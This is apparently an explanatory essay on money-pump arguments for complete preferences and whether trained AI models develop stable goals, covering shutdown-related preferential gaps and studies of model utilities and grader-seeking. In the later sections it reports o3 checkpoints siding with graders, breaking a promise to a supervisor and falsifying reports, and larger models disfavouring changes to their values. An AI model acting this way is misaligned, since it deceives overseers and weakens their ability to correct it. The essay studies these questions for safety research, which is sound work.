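- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
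- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will accept a small enough risk of Z to get X instead of Y, and it prefers Y to a small enough chance of X with Z otherwise.

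An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can work out the utilities from the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent prefers two candy bars to one and one to none, and we assign two bars a utility of 1 and none a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between one bar for certain and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of two bars and a 0.3 chance of none, then one bar has a utility of 0.7.

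This theorem shows only that preferences satisfying the axioms can be represented by a utility function. It doesn't cover trades, losses or exploiters, so showing that unexploitable agents have utility functions also requires, for each axiom, a money pump that exploits agents who violate it.

Gustafsson's book describes a money pump against agents that violate independence, such as one that prefers X to Y but would rather toss a coin for Y or Z than for X or Z. The agent holds a ticket that gives it Y on heads and Z on tails. It knows that if the coin lands heads, somebody will offer to swap Y for X, and that it will accept. The ticket therefore amounts to a coin toss for X or Z, which the agent likes less, so it pays a small fee now to prevent the later offer. It could have kept the original toss for free by refusing both deals.

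For the continuity axiom, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. Someone who won't accept any chance of sudden death in exchange for a second candy bar would pay a fixed fee to remove even the tiniest risk of dying. The exploiter almost certainly gives up nothing for the fee, but the person paying it does become slightly safer.

Completeness matters most, because an agent that violates it can't have a utility function. Gustafsson's money pumps for the full-strength versions of the other axioms also assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

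### An agent that can't rank two things

Thornley argued in 2023 that avoiding exploitation doesn't require completeness. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, even if a dollar is added to the egg. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference between two pots that each hold ten dollars, where one more dollar in either pot would decide the choice. Preferential gaps often go unnoticed because an agent that has to choose will still pick something, but an arbitrary pick doesn't show that it values the two options equally.

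The theorem can't assign a number to an outcome when gaps in the agent's preferences leave its value unsettled. In the candy example, an agent might prefer the sure bar when the chance of two bars is below 0.5, prefer the gamble when the chance is above 0.8, and not rank the two options in between. One bar then has no single utility, much as a bettor with separate buying and selling prices has no single credence.

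Let A+ be the egg plus a dollar, A the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but doesn't rank B against either. It holds A+, and an exploiter offers to swap A+ for B and then B for A. The agent has no preference against either swap. If it makes both, it has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

Thornley's solution is a policy of never taking an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down.

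| | Offered B for A+ | Then offered A for B | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks arbitrarily whenever it has no ranking | May accept | May accept | A+, B or A |
| Follows Thornley's policy | May accept | Refuses | A+ or B |

An agent that follows the policy stops at B, because it gave up A+ to get there and A is worse than A+. Stopping doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred A to B.

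The policy won't force an agent to choose the worse of two options if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose an agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because the agent prefers X to Y, but the agent also prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, it prefers X to Z too, so both remaining options are worse than X. An agent that foresaw this wouldn't have turned X down. An agent that didn't may be left with only options worse than X, but ignorance of coming offers can cost an agent with a utility function money too.

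The policy also requires memory, so two separate sessions could still each make one of the swaps. A shared list of rejected options would prevent this. Training the model to rank B against the other two options would also prevent it, but unlike the list, it would move the model towards a utility function.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley by outlining how to prove a theorem. For transitivity, he would charge an agent a penny for each swap around a circle. For completeness, he would take any two things the agent couldn't rank and swap them in whichever direction helped complete a circle, since the agent would have no reason to object. He would then apply the complete class theorem.

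Thornley replied that the first step shows only that preferences must be acyclic (free of circles), which is a weaker condition than transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't rank A against C, has no circle of preferences and still violates transitivity. Mongin makes the same criticism of the classic money pump in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012), and calls a 2010 paper by Gustafsson the most interesting attempt to fix the problem. Gustafsson replaces the three options with lotteries and applies a dominance principle to them.

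Some violations of this kind are easy to exploit. Suppose the agent is indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays $1 to swap it for B, pays another $1 to swap B for A, and then accepts C plus $1 in exchange for A. It has C again and is $1 poorer. The last trade works because adding any payment to one option breaks the indifference. If the agent instead can't rank A and C, an extra dollar may not make it prefer C to A, so it may refuse that trade.

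The complete class theorem does concern bad strategies, because it shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, all above 0. Suppose one policy yields 4 if it rains and 0 if it's dry, a second yields 0 if it rains and 4 if it's dry, and a third yields 1 either way. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two yields an average of 2 whether or not it rains, so the third is dominated. The third is also never the best choice, whatever the probability of rain. The first is best when rain is likelier than not, and the second is best when it isn't.

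But the payoffs of 4, 1 and 0 are already utilities. The theorem assumes a utility function and derives probabilities, so it can't show that an agent must have a utility function. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on his second step, in which the agent swaps things it can't rank, and Thornley's policy blocks that step.

Yudkowsky also objected that a rock can't follow a dominated strategy either, because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, avoids dominated strategies and still can't be viewed as a Bayesian utility maximizer. Thornley answered with an arbitrarily powerful agent that has the preferences over A+, A and B.

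This is a fair answer, but the difference won't show in a single run. An agent that swaps A+ for B and stops looks like a maximizer that prefers B. A tester would have to restart the agent several times. If it picks B over A+ in one run and A over B in another, no fixed utility function fits its choices. B would have to be worth at least as much as A+, and A at least as much as B, so A would be worth at least as much as A+, which contradicts the agent's preference for A+ over A. The tester would also have to offer it a direct choice between A+ and A, to confirm that it reliably takes the dollar and isn't choosing at random.

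### Whether such a policy is enough

Sami Petersen generalized the policy in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen distinguishes pumps that an agent's preferences require it to go along with from pumps that they only permit. Without uncertainty, even a short-sighted agent avoids the first kind if it has no cycle of preferences and indifferences that includes at least one strict preference. The egg-and-album pump is the second kind. To avoid those too, Petersen's agent picks any plan that it finds acceptable now and that wasn't worse at any earlier point than another plan it now finds acceptable.

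Petersen proves that this rule protects an agent that keeps choosing its favourite plan without predicting whether it will follow through, provided that the chance of each event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The rule also protects a sophisticated agent, even without that condition. Ordinary sophisticated choice isn't always enough without the rule, because it can lead an agent with gaps in its preferences to miss a better plan. A resolute agent is the easiest to protect.

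The work belongs to a debate about building AI that doesn't resist being switched off. Thornley has proposed giving such a system a preferential gap between outcomes where somebody presses its shutdown button and outcomes where nobody does. The proposal would fail if the system's gaps gradually closed as it made more choices, a process Petersen calls trammelling. Petersen argues trammelling doesn't happen when the agent can foresee the possible choices. When it can't, gaps close only if new options appear, and the number of options the agent can't rank against one another limits how far this goes.

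A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule just moves all the trammelling to the start. Once switched on, the agent somehow picks one of its acceptable plans, then acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

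Petersen is right that predictable behaviour later doesn't mean the agent had a complete ranking at the beginning. But the objection is more serious for shutdown, because if the agent has already settled on a plan in which nobody presses the button, its operators may not care that another plan was once equally acceptable.

Gustafsson rejects policies like Thornley's for a different reason. He holds that only the options an agent can still reach should affect its choice. Once the agent has given up A+, the lost dollar is a sunk cost, and refusing A because of it is irrational. He thinks the mistake is the first swap, and that a cautious agent would keep A+ to avoid a position where it might pick A.

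This caution defeats the simple pump, but Gustafsson argues that it exposes the agent to another, the Precaution Money Pump. In one such pump, A− is slightly worse than A, B+ is slightly better than B, and the agent can't rank any version of A against any version of B. The agent holds A+, and the exploiter makes up to four offers, stopping when the agent accepts one.

| Offer in exchange for A+ | What the cautious agent expects if it refuses | Its choice |
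|---|---|---|
| First: A | It may end up with A− | Accepts |
| Second: A− | It will get B+ | Either |
| Third: B+ | It may end up with B | Accepts |
| Fourth: B | It keeps A+ | Either |

Reading the table from the bottom up shows how the agent's caution about later offers affects its earlier choices. At the third offer, it would take B+ to avoid any risk of B. It might therefore take A− at the second, since it can't rank A− against B+. To avoid the risk of ending up with A−, it accepts A at the first, although refusing every offer would have left it with A+.

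An agent with Thornley's policy avoids exploitation here. It won't take A− after refusing A, or B after refusing B+, so it ends with A+ or B+. Whether rationality requires completeness therefore depends largely on whether an agent's past refusals may affect its present choice. As with resolute choice, Gustafsson's objection matters less to a developer, who can build a system that records its refusals.

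### Any behaviour maximizes something

Even an agent that satisfies all four axioms may not have goals in any ordinary sense. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. If a robot's motors follow a random number generator, we can define a function over the robot's whole history that gives 1 point for each movement it actually makes and 0 for any other. The robot's random movements then get the highest possible score. Similarly, the professor who lost $60 maximizes a function that gives the most points to the history with all three swaps. Because any behaviour counts as maximizing utility in this sense, calling a system a utility maximizer doesn't help predict what it will do.

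Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound, but holds that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. A common response in the same debate is that the theorems make testable predictions once we specify which outcomes or resources matter. For example, if we count energy as a resource and assume that a bacterium searching for food doesn't value swimming for its own sake, then swimming in circles is waste, and biologists can check whether real bacteria avoid it.

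Shah agrees about cases like this. He objects to concluding, only from the premise that a system is intelligent, that it will pursue goals dangerously. The bacterium argument needs the extra assumption about what the bacterium values, and the equivalent assumption about a future AI is what is in dispute.

Yudkowsky has since defended the assumption by arguing that scoring a system on later outcomes during training would remove a preference for histories full of circular trades. Arbital makes much the same point about reinforcement learning. This is a good argument about systems that learn from results, and Shah had already accepted that maximizing reward can lead to goal-directed behaviour. But a system trained to imitate text or follow a procedure faces much less pressure to lose that preference.

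An example from that exchange shows that agents can leave easy profits uncollected because they don't want the money. Students in a classroom stock market trade to make share prices display their favourite numbers, rather than to finish with the most pretend money. A critic replied that these students will soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who do care about it. That would happen if broke students had to stop trading, but not if the teacher kept topping up their accounts.

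### Which outcomes count as the same

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo looks for a definition of coherent behaviour that would give Yudkowsky's prediction some content. He means coherence of preferences and choices, not of credences. The utility theorem covers hypothetical preferences at one moment, but the prediction is about an AI's observable behaviour over time. Ngo considers two ways to connect the two.

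The first treats an outcome as a whole history of the world. Someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return may prefer a history that includes the round trip to one in which they stay home and keep the $150. Any choices could be explained this way, so no observed choices could count as incoherent, as Shah argues.

The second treats an outcome as the state of the world at one instant. This makes the round trip look like a mistake, but it makes some sensible aims look like mistakes too. An author may want at least one person to read their book in every one of the next thousand years. Any single snapshot of the world may fail to show whether this has happened, because the records could be lost or forged. The traveller also doesn't return to exactly the same state. They are older and remember the trip, and no theorem rules out caring about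 such differences.

Ngo also notes that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, though he expects a very capable AI to protect its own. He concludes that the prediction has content only if we sort outcomes by the features people consider important, and that the standard theorems then no longer support it. He later wrote that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, but still stood by his overall argument.

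Gustafsson answers the problem of the sunburned traveller by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. He argues that it's irrational to care whether one could have kept A for free, so paying for A is a loss and the professor can't redescribe it as a different prize. This works for a theory of rationality, which may include standards for what is worth caring about, but it can't be used to predict what a trained model will care about.

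### From unexploitable choice to large-scale goals

We need several further premises to conclude that a system nobody can exploit pursues goals on a large scale.

The first is that the system's preferences are complete, or nearly so. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this, and Yudkowsky expects it of powerful AI. Thornley and Petersen deny that the threat of exploitation is enough to produce it.

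The system must also care mainly about how the world turns out, not about its own conduct or following a procedure. Yudkowsky thinks training on results will produce this. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he bases this on what developers want and how they train, not on the theorems. In 2019 Ngo knew of no compelling argument that AI would care about states instead of histories, and he thought histories better described what people care about. Someone who values keeping promises for its own sake, for instance, cares about more than the final result. Grace and Bales both expect some selection pressure against exploitable preferences, but that pressure alone doesn't determine what the preferences are about.

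More resources must also help the system achieve its goal. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made this assumption explicit in a model of a world divided into regions. If an agent's utility doesn't depend on what happens in a region, and it can use that region's resources to gain utility elsewhere, it will use them, even if people live there. The twitching robot doesn't meet this condition because it already has the highest possible score. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, proved a related result without assuming anything about resources. For most reward functions drawn at random, the best strategy for a far-sighted agent tends to keep more final states within reach. Developers don't draw their reward functions at random, so anyone who relies on Turner's result has to argue that real training produces goals typical of those random draws. Turner believes this gap doesn't matter much.

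Finally, the system must plan far enough ahead, and have enough freedom to act, for acquiring those resources to be worthwhile. Eric Drexler has proposed building advanced AI as a collection of separate services, each with limited time and resources. Such a service could be impossible to exploit and still have no use for resources beyond its current task.

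## Examine the evidence on stable goals in trained models

The theorems don't show whether trained models have stable goals. Researchers can test this directly by giving a model many choices and checking whether one set of preferences explains all its decisions.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often each model chose each outcome. The list produces 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected the most informative ones to ask about.

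They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μₓ and variance σₓ², and likewise for y, then

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. When the fitted numbers also predict comparisons that the researchers held back, the choices look as though they come from one noisy ranking.

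The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. A text predictor can inherit cycles from the speakers it imitates, as Goldstein argues, but such cycles seem to be rare for these outcomes. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their prizes, as the expected-utility rule requires.

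Choices in free text followed the fitted utilities less closely. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option just over 60% of the time. Larger models also placed less value on futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. This resembles the self-protection that Omohundro and Ngo expect of capable systems, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

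These results suggest that more capable models have more consistent stated preferences. They don't show that exploitation caused the consistency, because the study didn't compare exploited models with unexploited ones. The models' utilities also became more alike with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect comes from overlapping training text.

### What a good fit can hide

Averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options removes one kind of inconsistency from the data. If a model always picks the option listed first, it chooses each outcome half the time, so the analysis treats it as indifferent. But a trader who controls the order can still get it to trade either outcome for the other.

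*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices between investment portfolios fit standard axioms of rational preference about the economic content. But the models often gave different weights to identical portfolios when the labels or positions changed. If a label's effect is worth more than a cent to a model, a trader can charge it a cent to exchange a portfolio for an identical one with the label it prefers. So choices that fit a utility function on average can still be exploitable in a particular format.

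Forced choices also make it hard to recognise a preferential gap, such as the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Mazeika and colleagues use the decisiveness of a model's choices as a sign of completeness. Suppose the egg has an average utility of 0, the egg plus a dollar 1, and the album 0.5. Give each version of the egg a variance of 0.1 and the album a variance of 100. The formula then predicts these choices:

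| Choice | How often the model takes the first option |
|---|---|
| Egg plus a dollar, or egg | 99% |
| Egg plus a dollar, or album | 52% |
| Album, or egg | 52% |

An agent that can't rank the album against either version of the egg, and picks arbitrarily, could produce almost the same numbers. The fitted model would describe the agent's choices well even though the agent has no complete ranking. A near-even split could also mean that two outcomes are almost tied. To separate these cases, a tester can add money to one option and see how much it takes to make the AI's choice reliable.

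One trend runs against the prediction that capability removes exploitable preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and another sum up to 60 months later. As models grew, a hyperbolic discount curve fitted their choices better and an exponential curve fitted them worse. Under exponential discounting, a payment loses the same fraction of its value for each month of delay, so the ranking of two future payments never changes as they approach. Hyperbolic discounting allows that ranking to reverse.

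Suppose an agent values a payment due in t months at its amount divided by 1 + 0.1t. It must choose between $1,000 in 12 months and $1,200 in 15 months.

| | $1,000 payment | $1,200 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Value today | $455 | $480 |
| Value 12 months from now | $1,000 | $923 |

If it starts with the $1,000 payment, it will pay a dollar to swap that for the $1,200 one today, and another dollar to swap back a year later. It then has the original payment and $2 less. This weakens the argument that models will have consistent goals because inconsistent ones can be exploited, since the larger models' answers moved towards a known money pump. However, the study tested only choices made on one date, so it didn't show that a model would make the second swap.

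### From cycles in answers to cycles of trades

A trader could still exploit a model with a low rate of cycles, because the trader needs only one cycle that the model repeats reliably. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so if one triple in a thousand formed a cycle, there would be more than 20,000 cycles, though random variation would account for some of them.

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) looks for cycles in choices that matter for a task. A model sees a problem with a clear objective and chooses between two resources at a time, such as cards in a game. A program turns the answers into a graph and finds every cycle. The researchers then ask the model whether it wants to change its preferences to remove each one. This comes close to the self-repair that Omohundro described, except that someone else has to point out the cycle, and the model's weights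 don't change when it says "yes".

Neither experiment makes the model trade anything. Cyclic answers might not lead to losses, because a model that remembers earlier trades could refuse to complete the cycle, and a small fee might be enough to deter it from trading. A direct test would give the model a budget and one item, then offer it a series of swaps, each for a small fee. The tester would run the swaps once in a shared conversation and once in fresh sessions that show only the current item and offer. If the model completes the cycle only in fresh sessions, remembering earlier trades prevents the loss, but its preferences may still be cyclic. If it never completes the cycle, the cycles found by questionnaire have little practical importance.

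### Consistent mistakes and random ones

A model could rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire and still fail to pursue any of them through a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how models fail by giving them the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and approaches 1 if its mistakes cancel out. It does not measure whether credences obey the probability axioms.

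The main analysis uses a logarithmic measure of error, but squared distances are easier to follow. If a question has four options and A is right, each wrong answer has an error of 2.

| What the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| All four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

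Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern. When the researchers compared attempts at the same science question or software repair, the long attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the short ones, although their accuracy was similar.

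Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size. These results were very noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these transformers larger reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

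This weakens the prediction that more capable systems will automatically pursue goals more steadily over long tasks. But the transformers in the last experiment learned by copying correct steps, and training on the final result might have penalized accumulated errors more.

Error-incoherence seems a poor measure of whether a model lacks goals. The model in the last row of the table scores highest because it is nearly always right and its few errors are occasional slips. A model that always answers B may believe something false without having an unwanted goal. An agent with a firm goal may also act differently each time, as a chess player can vary the opening while always trying to win.

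Hägele and colleagues also point out that what training rewarded in their tasks did not differ meaningfully from what developers intended. Where the two do differ, the researchers worry that consistent errors will dominate as models improve. Their results therefore don't rule out a model that becomes very good at pursuing a badly chosen reward.

The study also doesn't test exploitability. Gustafsson's professor, who pays $60 to end up with the contract they started with, would have zero error-incoherence if they made the same three swaps every time. A model that answers hard questions at random could have much higher error-incoherence and still have no cycle that a trader could exploit.

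### Learning to side with the grader

Reinforcement learning could produce goal-directed behaviour without an exploiter. A grader, usually a program, scores a model's work. The model could learn to do the work as intended, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is called reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, getting a high reward through unintended actions. A model that refrains from cheating only because the grader might detect it is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking.

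Both kinds of model behave alike when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another.
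2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that didn't mention the preferences.
4. They measured how far the two copies' behaviour differed in the direction the grader supposedly wanted.

Each set of documents gave two parties opposite preferences, and some sets left the grader out for comparison. In early trials that described only one party's wishes, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also avoided putting the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

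The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

They then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some longer coding tasks.

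Another experiment put honesty in conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool that would let it complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same high rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

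One run can't establish how common this effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the o3 result, because Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a measurable change of this kind.

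Højmark and colleagues' result supports the conclusion that training can produce something like a general goal. It doesn't test the inference from exploitability to consistency, because no trader exploited o3 in these experiments. The result also gives another explanation for goal-directed behaviour, so finding a model that pursues reward consistently wouldn't show that exploitation had made it consistent.

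Reward-seeking also doesn't make a model hard to exploit. The late checkpoint's choice between honesty and finishing the job changed with its beliefs about the grader, so someone who could change those beliefs could change its behavior.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Selection explains how a tendency can spread through training even if developers never reward it directly. Suppose 20% of a model's replies involve thinking about the grader, and these replies succeed 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. If training made replies more common in proportion to their success, the new share would be

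(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.16 / 0.56 = 29%.

The Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, gives the same change from the covariance between the trait and the reward, a measure of how far they vary together:

change in share = covariance / average reward = 0.048 / 0.56 = 0.086.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning. In its toy experiment, a trait that was not part of the reward rose when it was positively correlated with reward and fell when the correlation was negative. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation from population genetics. The model's developers fitted one constant to a single run, then used the equation to predict how much each part of the reward would improve. Across 318 runs, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

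Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The framework is meant to provide measurements for testing arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative. One such argument is the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which reward-seeking could prevail even if it was very rare at first, provided that the training was varied enough.

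A simplified example shows why variety in training matters. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks, and a general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of each local trick. Each success multiplies the weight of the strategy behind it by 1.01. The general strategy gains weight from every task, while a local trick gains weight only from tasks in its own environment.

| Number of environments | Growth of each local trick | Growth of the general strategy | Final weight of general strategy relative to one trick |
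|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,959 times | 20,959 times | 0.001 |
| 2 | 145 times | 20,959 times | 0.14 |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 20,959 times | 7.7 |

With ten environments, the general strategy overtakes the local tricks even though it never works better than a trick does in its own environment. The calculation assumes that success in one environment strengthens the strategy equally in all the others, which may not be true of real training.

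The same pressure favours arithmetic, careful checking and any other skill that transfers, so it doesn't specifically select for goals. Reward-seeking has an advantage over these skills only if thinking about the grader improves results beyond what the skills achieve alone. Developers can reduce that advantage by making graders harder to predict or by rewarding the intended work more accurately.

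In the Price equation, cyclic preferences that never affect the reward have zero covariance with it, so selection makes them neither more nor less common. If a trader regularly exploits a model's cyclic preferences to take reward from it, the covariance is negative and these preferences should become rarer. This supports Omohundro's claim only for losses that occur in training.
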